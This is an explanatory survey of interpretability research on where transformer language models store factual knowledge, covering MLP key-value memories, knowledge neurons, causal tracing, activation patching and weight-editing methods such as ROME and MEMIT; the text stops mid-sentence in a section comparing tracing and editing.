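# Where language models store facts in their weights, and what moving weight changes between models shows

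## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored in a model's weights?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. What it has learned about the world, such as which city is the capital of France, is stored only in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers a prompt. The weights don't contain a readable list of facts, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, have to run experiments to find out which weights hold a given fact and which weights put it to use. One method is to teach a model something new, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and copy all or part of the difference into another model.

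People who say that weights "hold" a fact can be making at least four different claims, and what such an experiment can establish depends on which one they mean. Telling the claims apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets from the prompt to the answer.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The running example comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025). A model learns in training that an invented man, John Doe, lives in Tokyo. It then has to continue the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".

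The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo-7b, the open model of about seven billion weights that Feng and colleagues used for most of their work, splits this prompt into ten tokens, one per word. The model then replaces each token with a vector. The seven-billion-weight model that Wang and Veitch (2025) studied in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, for example, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward block).

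From here on the model keeps one running vector at each of the ten positions. This is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream with the attention output already in it. The stream at any depth is thus the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that earlier layers added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution, but by default information stays in the stream and travels upward.

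Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At "speak", a head computes a query vector from the stream, and it computes a key and a value at "speak" and each earlier position. It scores each key against the query and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at "speak". Heads in these models use only the current and earlier positions, so the stream at "John" can't contain anything about "Doe", and "Doe" is the first position at which the model has the whole name.

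The MLP works on each position separately and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. One common reading is that the rows of $W_1$ test the stream for patterns and the columns of $W_2$ hold what the MLP adds when a pattern matches. That makes the MLP a natural suspect for a lookup such as John Doe to Tokyo. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "speak" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

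These matrices are the model's weights, and the vectors that flow through them are activations, which change with every prompt. A change in activations can greatly alter a model's answers even when the weights stay the same. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that misleading statements in the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one dataset from 79.4% to 22.4%.

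Feng and colleagues define a component as one MLP or one attention head at a given layer and token position. This unit is convenient but can mislead, because the MLP of layer 10 at "Doe" and the MLP of layer 10 at "speak" are the same matrices applied twice. Someone who locates a fact "in the MLP at Doe" has found the token at which the model uses certain weights, but the model uses those same weights at every other token too.

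### Training and the weight change

In pretraining, a model works through trillions of tokens of text. At each one an optimiser nudges the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes a little more probable. Finetuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller collection, for instance a few dozen sentences about invented people. If $W$ stands for the weights before a stretch of training and $W'$ for the weights after it, the weight change is $W' - W$. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, give the formula for putting part of it into the old model:

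$$\tilde W = W + \gamma \circ (W' - W),$$

where $\gamma$ is a mask of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Ones everywhere give back the finetuned model, zeros everywhere the old one, and anything in between is a graft.

It isn't obvious how a change to a matrix that the model uses on every prompt could affect John Doe and leave the weather alone. The simplest possible change shows how. Take two vectors $a$ and $b$ and add their outer product $ba^\top$ to the matrix. For an incoming activation $x$, as Wang and Veitch write it out for attention outputs,

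$$(W + ba^\top)\,x = Wx + \langle a, x\rangle\, b.$$

The model adds $b$ in proportion to how far $x$ points along $a$. If $a$ lines up with the activation that "John Doe" produces, and $b$ with whatever later layers treat as "Tokyo", the matrix now stores a fact. On a prompt about the weather, $\langle a, x\rangle$ is close to zero, so the model adds almost none of $b$. Real weight changes are more complicated, but Feng and colleagues point to evidence that they are often low-rank, meaning that a few terms of this kind make up most of the change. Such a change only has an effect if earlier parts of the network produce an activation that matches $a$ and later parts can use $b$.

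### Facts and what follows from them

Nief and colleagues follow an old convention and treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (John Doe, lives in, Tokyo). To test whether a model knows the fact, researchers give it the subject and relation in a prompt and measure how probable the object is as the continuation. "The model knows the fact" is then a statement about how the model behaves on a certain kind of prompt. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes, so a correct account of where a fact is stored may hold for only one way of asking about it.

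The statement that the people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, by contrast, is an implication of the finetuned fact. It follows when that fact is combined with another stored in the model, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. The chain has two hops, John Doe to Tokyo and Tokyo to Japanese. Finetuning supplies the first hop here, but it can also supply the second. Feng and colleagues test this with a model that is finetuned on the fact that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and must then name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. In both cases they measure success by how high the right answer ranks among a fixed list of options.

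A model that answers a factual question without help from the prompt is doing out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* traces the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, where it meant recalling facts from training that are not in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is processing. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally. If the model writes "1989" first, the reasoning is in-context, because the intermediate step is now in the context window.

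The term "out-of-context reasoning" also covers cases that don't involve two-hop chains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could say that the unnamed city was Paris. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues train models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then ask how a and c compare. Evans notes that other definitions exist. The definition that fits experiments on finetuned facts is narrower than his. It requires the model to correctly answer a question about an implication of a fact that it saw only in training.

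Evans also admits that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it. This is a good reason to work with invented people. Pretraining text can't have mentioned what language an invented man's neighbours speak, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

### False facts and counterfactual facts

Researchers describe invented data as "counterfactual", a word that causes confusion because it has at least two largely unrelated meanings in this literature.

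A statement that a model is trained on can contradict the real world. Nief and colleagues built a training set from real films and actors but shuffled the casts, so that Keanu Reeves stars in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep. A model may well have learned the true cast in pretraining, in which case the new statement competes with it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* also uses misleading statements that contradict the real world, which it calls "counterfactual", but they appear only in the prompt and never enter the weights.

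The other is a statement that contradicts a different training set. Feng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on sentences like "John Doe dax Tokyo", where "dax" is an invented verb. They trained another copy on the same 80 names with the cities randomly reassigned, so that Tokyo might go to Jane Doe. They call the reassigned pairings counterfactual facts. Since "dax" means nothing, neither set of pairings is true or false, and neither contradicts anything the model had already learned.

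From here on, "false fact" means a trained-in statement that contradicts the real world, and "counterfactual fact" means a fact whose pairing differs from that in another training set. Success with counterfactual facts does not show whether a model learns a falsehood as readily as a truth.

### Four claims behind "stored here"

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, offer an exact definition of storage. Give each subject $i$ a key vector $k_i$ and each possible object $j$ a value vector $v_j$, and let $f(i)$ be the right object for subject $i$. An MLP $g$ stores the facts if, for every subject and every wrong object $j$,

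$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)}\rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j\rangle.$$

In words, the output for John Doe has to match Tokyo better than it matches any other city. This definition depends on the keys and values, which in a working transformer come from the surrounding network. If the same MLP is put into a network that represents John Doe by a different vector, it may no longer store anything about him. Dugan and colleagues got whole MLPs to work as exchangeable fact stores, but in a setup they had designed for this. In a one-layer transformer, they replaced one MLP with another that stored new facts. The model gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. In a large pretrained model, nobody has the list of keys and values, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

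Suppose someone announces that John Doe's city sits in the MLP of layer 10 at the token "Doe". They might mean any of the following:

- one can read "Tokyo" out of the activations here;
- changing this place changes the answer;
- finetuning wrote the fact into the weights at work here;
- this place alone is enough to produce the answer.

Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and none of them follows automatically from another.

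The usual tool for reading information out is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. A successful probe $g$ establishes, in the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g(h)=c\}\big] \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

that is, some function of the activation $h$ gets the concept $c$ right nearly always. Whether the model itself uses that function is a separate matter. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may latch onto something merely correlated with the property, and they recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. A clean case of unused information comes from image models that count objects, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025): in the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, yet replacing those activations no longer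 affected the prediction. In the middle layers it was the other way round, with replacements flipping the prediction where probes found little. For claims about weights there is a further problem. The residual stream carries things along, so a probe that finds "Tokyo" at layer 10 will succeed just as well if layer 3 put it there.

Changing part of a model and observing its answer gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. If removing a component makes the right answer disappear, the component is necessary, but it may not contain the fact. Removing the part that recognises the name "John Doe", or the part that turns Tokyo into Japanese, makes the model fail the prompt even though the link from John Doe to Tokyo is intact. The test can also miss a place where the fact is stored, because a model that stores it in two places may still answer correctly after losing either one. Editing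 a component to get a different answer is even weaker evidence that the fact is stored there. Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful with optimised edits at 16 attention heads selected by a probe, but edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

Finding out whether training wrote the fact in a particular place requires the model's weights from before and after training. A difference in a component's weights is weak evidence, since finetuning changes every component to some extent. A better test is to copy one component's new weights into the old model and check whether "Japanese" becomes more probable. Another is to hold some layers fixed during finetuning and check what the model fails to learn.

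A stronger claim is that one place is enough, meaning that a model with only that place changed should give the answer about as reliably as the fully finetuned model. The rest of the network still has to parse the prompt and turn the result into a word. Researchers have mostly tested sufficiency by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction of copying affects what is tested. Copying from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the copied part is sufficient, copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and the two results can differ.

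Nief and colleagues argue that patching cannot show whether a component retrieved a fact or passed on what an earlier component had retrieved, because the copied activation overwrites everything that had flowed into that point. Swapping weights leaves the component's input unchanged and changes only what the component does with it. They test whether a part of the finetuned model is sufficient for recalling the fact by grafting only that part, and whether it is necessary by grafting everything else.

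*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that attention heads can be necessary for a task and contain decodable information about it without carrying the instruction for which operation to perform. In one Qwen model, removing five heads reduced log-probability by 1.875 nats on the addition and subtraction of clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's original activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, these results would justify labeling the heads "time arithmetic". But when Quirke moved their activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 it rose with activations from a control prompt that also called for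 subtraction. The heads had carried over the general context of the prompt but no instruction to add. Quirke studied arithmetic and activations, so the results don't directly measure how facts are stored, but probing and ablation are also standard evidence for where facts are stored.

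## Where do facts learned in pretraining appear to be stored?

Researchers who have looked for facts in pretrained language models have mostly concluded that the MLPs store them. The evidence comes from very different networks, including small ones that were never trained on natural language, though people often cite it as a single body of evidence.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

The idea starts from the formula for the MLP. Call the rows of its first matrix $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the columns of its second matrix $b_1, b_2, \dots$. Without the bias terms, the MLP computes

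$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(\langle a_i, h\rangle)\, b_i .$$

Each term belongs to one hidden neuron, which compares the incoming stream $h$ with $a_i$ and adds $b_i$ in proportion to the match. This is the outer product $ba^\top$ from earlier with a nonlinear function in the middle. Researchers in this area call $a_i$ a key, $b_i$ a value, and the pair a memory. Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them anew from each prompt, while the MLP's keys and values are fixed weights. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance between MLPs and attention. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, so a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would have 16,384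 memories in each layer.

Take two facts: the capital of France is Paris, and the capital of the USA is Washington. Suppose that only two dimensions of the stream matter for the match, with $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and that in later layers $b_1$ stands for "Paris" and $b_2$ for "Washington". At the token "France" the stream is $(0.9, 0.2)$, so the MLP adds $0.9\,b_1 + 0.2\,b_2$, which favors Paris. At "USA" the stream is $(0.1, 0.8)$, so the MLP adds $0.1\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, which favors Washington.

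In the prompt "France has its capital in", a model that looks up the fact at "France" does so before it has processed the word "capital". The MLP would therefore have to add several facts about France at once, such as its capital, language and currency, and some later part of the network would have to select the capital.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, were the first to examine at length what such memories contain. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in layers 1 to 9, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and more often topics in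 layers 10 to 16, such as television programmes.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that actually followed the key's best-matching text. In the lower layers this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any individual memory. The study supports the view that MLPs in a trained language model act as pattern matchers, but it tested continuations of text and didn't look for facts with a subject, a relation and an object.

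### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such facts directly. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and gave it prompts like "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each hidden neuron at the blank by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up how strongly the probability $P$ of the right answer responded along the way:

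$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference.

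These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the average of about four reflects their choice of threshold and doesn't show how many neurons a fact occupies. The test of setting neurons to zero is also partly circular. For a single neuron, the integral used to select neurons equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero, so the test measured the same effect they had used to choose the neurons.

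Their test on new text is more independent. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject, with a random word blanked out. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to the relation rather than the individual fact.

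### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, so they could not have found a lookup that happens at the subject's name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights and predicts text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching and needs three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

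1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they replace the activation with the one from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

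Write $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,h}[o]$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, the corrupted run and the run with activation $h$ restored. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, just under half. Restoring it in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately at the last subject token. The MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

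Restoring the clean activation at the subject token could help only because it identifies the building in the prompt. In that case, the 8.7 points would show where the model identifies the subject, not where it finds Seattle. Another experiment by Meng and colleagues partly addresses this. They again restored the stream at the subject token, but held all MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring it in higher layers helped nearly as much as before. So the clean name helped only after the MLPs between those layers had processed it. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

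From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, and tested the idea by rewriting the weights of a single one, a method they named ROME.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 XL uses its middle MLPs at the subject's last token when it recalls facts, but weaker evidence about where it stores them. Because the noise affects only the subject, the method mostly detects places that information about the subject passes through and could easily miss weights that matter for the relation. Like all activation patching, it also copies activations, not weights.

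### Enriching, passing on, extracting

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

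The first experiment prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%. This experiment and other interventions led to a three-step account.

In the first step, enrichment, the stream at the last subject token ("Music") gathers information about the subject as it passes through the early layers. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the stream into a ranking of the vocabulary and counting how many of its top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the outputs of the early MLPs at that token reduced the share by about 88%, whereas removing attention outputs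 reduced it by less than 30%. Enrichment is the lookup of several facts at once that the France example required, but it is rather imprecise. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the second step, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token. In the third, the last token attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer. It was the top token in the MLP output in only 31.3%. Before extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens, in the residual stream at the subject token, so attention was doing more than forwarding an answer that already stood out.

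Some of the knowledge may be in the attention weights. The matrix that a head applies to what it reads can map a subject to one of its attributes. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrix, applied to one of the subject's tokens, ranked the right attribute in the top ten. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. The calculation is approximate, because a head in a running model reads the enriched stream rather than the bare token, but the result still makes it hard to claim that facts are stored only in the MLPs.

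Geva and colleagues write of "early" MLPs and Meng and colleagues of "middle" ones, but they disagree less than these labels suggest. Meng and colleagues measured the largest effect at the subject token in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, which is less than a third of the way up the model.

### Do newer models work the same way?

Both of these studies used models of the GPT family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025) repeated versions of those experiments on 17 models, with 100 correctly completed prompts for each. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring activations at the last subject token had the largest effect in early MLPs, as in the earlier studies. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the output of early attention also had a large effect. In the 1.5-billion-weight versions, the attention effect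 was concentrated in the fourth layer. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

A second experiment suggested the opposite. It restored the stream but held the output of one kind of component at its corrupted value, in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table gives the fraction of the restoration effect that disappeared.

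| Held at corrupted value | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70% | 89% | 84% | 84% |
| Attention | 31% | 11% | 8% | 0% |

By this test, the MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two that were supposed to depend on it. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, since information can take other routes when one layer is blocked. In a third test, they set the outputs of attention or of the MLPs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many words related to the subject remained among the top 50. Removing early attention caused a substantial drop in the Qwen-based models, but the results did not divide neatly by model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights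 gave inconsistent results.

These experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that attention is combining the tokens of the subject's name. The last token of a name can receive information about the earlier tokens only through attention. If a Qwen model combines "Space" and "Needle" in its fourth layer, then restoring attention there will recover the model's representation of the subject, and removing it will destroy that representation, wherever the fact about Seattle is stored. Choe and colleagues say the cause of the difference between models is unclear, and one of their two hypotheses is that the models split names into tokens differently. The study gives good reason not to apply a map of GPT-2 to other models, but it is much weaker evidence that Qwen stores facts in attention weights.

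*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the older hypothesis that lower and middle MLPs often support facts, while upper layers matter for some multi-step calculations. It makes no causal claims. For the part about facts, it cites the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, although that study found mostly superficial text patterns in the lower layers. Its reference model is a Qwen.

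### What an MLP can hold, and at what cost

Another group of researchers builds MLPs designed to store facts. This work shows what an MLP can do and how many weights it needs, but not where GPT-2 stores facts about the Space Needle.

Any method of storing facts needs a minimum number of bits. If each of 1,000 subjects can have any of 1,000 objects, there are $1000^{1000}$ possible sets of facts, so specifying one set takes $1000 \log_2 1000$, or about 10,000 bits, which is about ten bits per fact. In general, if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $K \log V$ for $K$ subjects and $V$ objects. Dugan and colleagues cite several measurements in which the capacity of trained language models grows at this best possible rate.

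A separate neuron for every fact would be very wasteful by comparison. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, one neuron has a row and a column of that length, which makes 8,192 weights for a single fact. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, object to the picture of facts in individual neurons for this reason: its capacity grows too slowly to match that of trained models. Their own construction spreads every fact over all the neurons. In its simplest form, a single matrix stores a sum of outer products, one for each fact:

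$$W = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\, k_j^\top ,$$

where, as before, $k_j$ is the vector that represents subject $j$ when it reaches the MLP and $v_{f(j)}$ is the vector of its object. Multiplying $W$ by $k_i$ gives the right object plus a little of every other object whose subject resembles subject $i$. Garcia and colleagues call the unwanted part cross-talk. Their full construction is an MLP that first transforms the subject vectors so that they overlap less. It can store a number of facts proportional to $W/\log W$ with $W$ weights, which is the best possible rate, and for the same number of facts it needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than an earlier construction.

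Storing a fact is not enough for a transformer to use it. The definition of storage introduced earlier only requires the right object to score higher than every wrong one. Garcia and colleagues call the difference between these scores the margin. In the France example, it is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ if the vectors for Paris and Washington have length 1 and don't overlap. If attention mixes in information from neighbouring words and the stream at "France" arrives as $(0.5, 0.6)$, the same MLP gives Washington. Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to find a subject among meaningless tokens and return its object. When they inserted MLPs of increasing width, the MLPs stored all the facts as soon as the smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer's accuracy caught up only once the margins were clearly larger.

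The size of MLP needed to store a set of facts also depends on their objects. Facts whose objects have very similar vectors need a larger MLP. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of how well a set of object vectors can be told apart, and it predicted the required MLP size with an $R^2$ above 97%, both for constructed MLPs and for MLPs trained on the same facts. This agreement shows that ordinary training can find solutions as efficient as the constructed ones. However, the trained MLPs were small networks that learned nothing else, so it is unclear whether a language model arranges its facts in the same way.

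### Facts in the embeddings

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that a transformer can store facts in its embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, instead of in the MLP. They study a one-layer transformer that has to name the right object for each pair of $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation. Each subject's embedding combines the vectors for all $R$ of its answers, and the MLP only selects the answer that matches the relation in the prompt. They prove that embeddings with a dimension proportional to $R \log N$ are enough, and that the MLP's width needs to grow no faster. The total number of weights is about the same as when a large MLP stores the facts, but most of them are in the embedding table.

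Small transformers trained on invented facts learned this solution on their own. To check that the MLP was acting as a selector, Ravfogel and colleagues froze it and replaced the subject embeddings with ones built for new facts. The model answered correctly about those facts without further training. Dugan and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a one-layer transformer they designed, where swapping in a new MLP gave the model new facts. An MLP can therefore store facts or retrieve facts stored elsewhere, and its position in the network isn't enough to tell which it does.

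Pretrained models seem to lie somewhere in between. In their 2023 study, Geva and colleagues applied their count of related words to the subject's token embeddings before any layer had processed them. The average of those embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, compared with nearly 50% for the enriched stream in later layers. So the embeddings contain some of the information, but the layers add most of it. This is expected for names of several tokens, since neither "Space" nor "Needle" can have the facts about the Space Needle in its own embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the combined vector may form in intermediate layers instead. That would closely resemble the enriched subject of the three-step account, and their proof also covers a version in which attention heads do the selecting. The facts about a name would then still come from the early MLPs.

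The two forms of storage grow differently when a question has more than one hop, such as who the mother of someone's wife is. Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways for a transformer to answer a question of $k$ hops without writing out the intermediate answers. It can have a lookup table in each of $k$ layers, with MLPs whose width is proportional to $N \cdot R$, storing the facts again for each hop. Or it can store the answers to all chains of relations in each subject's embedding, whose length then grows with $R^k$. With ten relations and two hops, this takes 100 answers per subject instead of ten. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, a single layer is enough, with embeddings of length proportional to $R \log N + k$.

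## Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

An edit can succeed in a place where the model never stored the fact, so success alone does not show where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues used ROME to rewrite a single middle MLP of GPT-2 XL so that, for instance, the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. They took the success of such edits as confirmation that these MLPs store facts. Many other researchers have checked their own claims about location in the same way, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help in changing it.

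### How ROME rewrites a fact

In locate-then-edit methods, the researcher picks a layer, usually with the help of causal tracing, and then changes the second matrix of that layer's MLP, $W_2$. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) does this for one fact at a time.

ROME uses the words "key" and "value" a little differently from the account in which every hidden neuron has its own key. Here the key $k$ is the whole list of hidden activations inside the MLP at the last token of the subject, and the value is $W_2 k$, the vector that the MLP then adds to the stream. The aim is to make the key of the Space Needle, $k_*$, produce a new value $v_*$ while disturbing all other keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values that the MLP already handles, the task is to

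$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_* .$$

The solution is a single outer product added to the old matrix:

$$\hat W = W_2 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_2 k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target value $v_*$ and the value the MLP currently produces. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. Because the edit is an outer product, it also applies the same change to other keys $k$, in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. The matrix $C = KK^\top$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among keys. Its inverse makes the edit depend less on those directions and more on what is unusual about the Space Needle.

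The researchers get $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name, preceded by each of 50 short random texts, and averaging the hidden activations. They get $v_*$ by using gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit doesn't also change the model's description of what the Space Needle is.

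Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true object remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original wording, but the true object remained more probable in only 40.4% of cases with similar subjects. When they tried edits at different layers and tokens, ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, the region causal tracing had identified.

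ROME has two well-known successors. MEMIT, from the same group, edits many facts together and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. AlphaEdit adds the restriction that the change $\Delta$ must have no effect on a set of keys $K_0$ from pretraining, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe all three as solutions to one problem, which is to minimise

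$$\lambda_1\|(W_2+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_2+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the new facts and $K_0$ and $V_0$ the old keys and values. MEMIT balances the two terms. Letting $\lambda_1$ grow without limit forces the model to take in the new facts exactly, as in ROME, and letting $\lambda_2$ grow without limit gives AlphaEdit's protection of the old ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits made one after another, but editing in a single batch still worked with 10,000 facts.

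### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found that the results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether they also agreed for individual facts. If so, when tracing finds one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

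They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back when they restored MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

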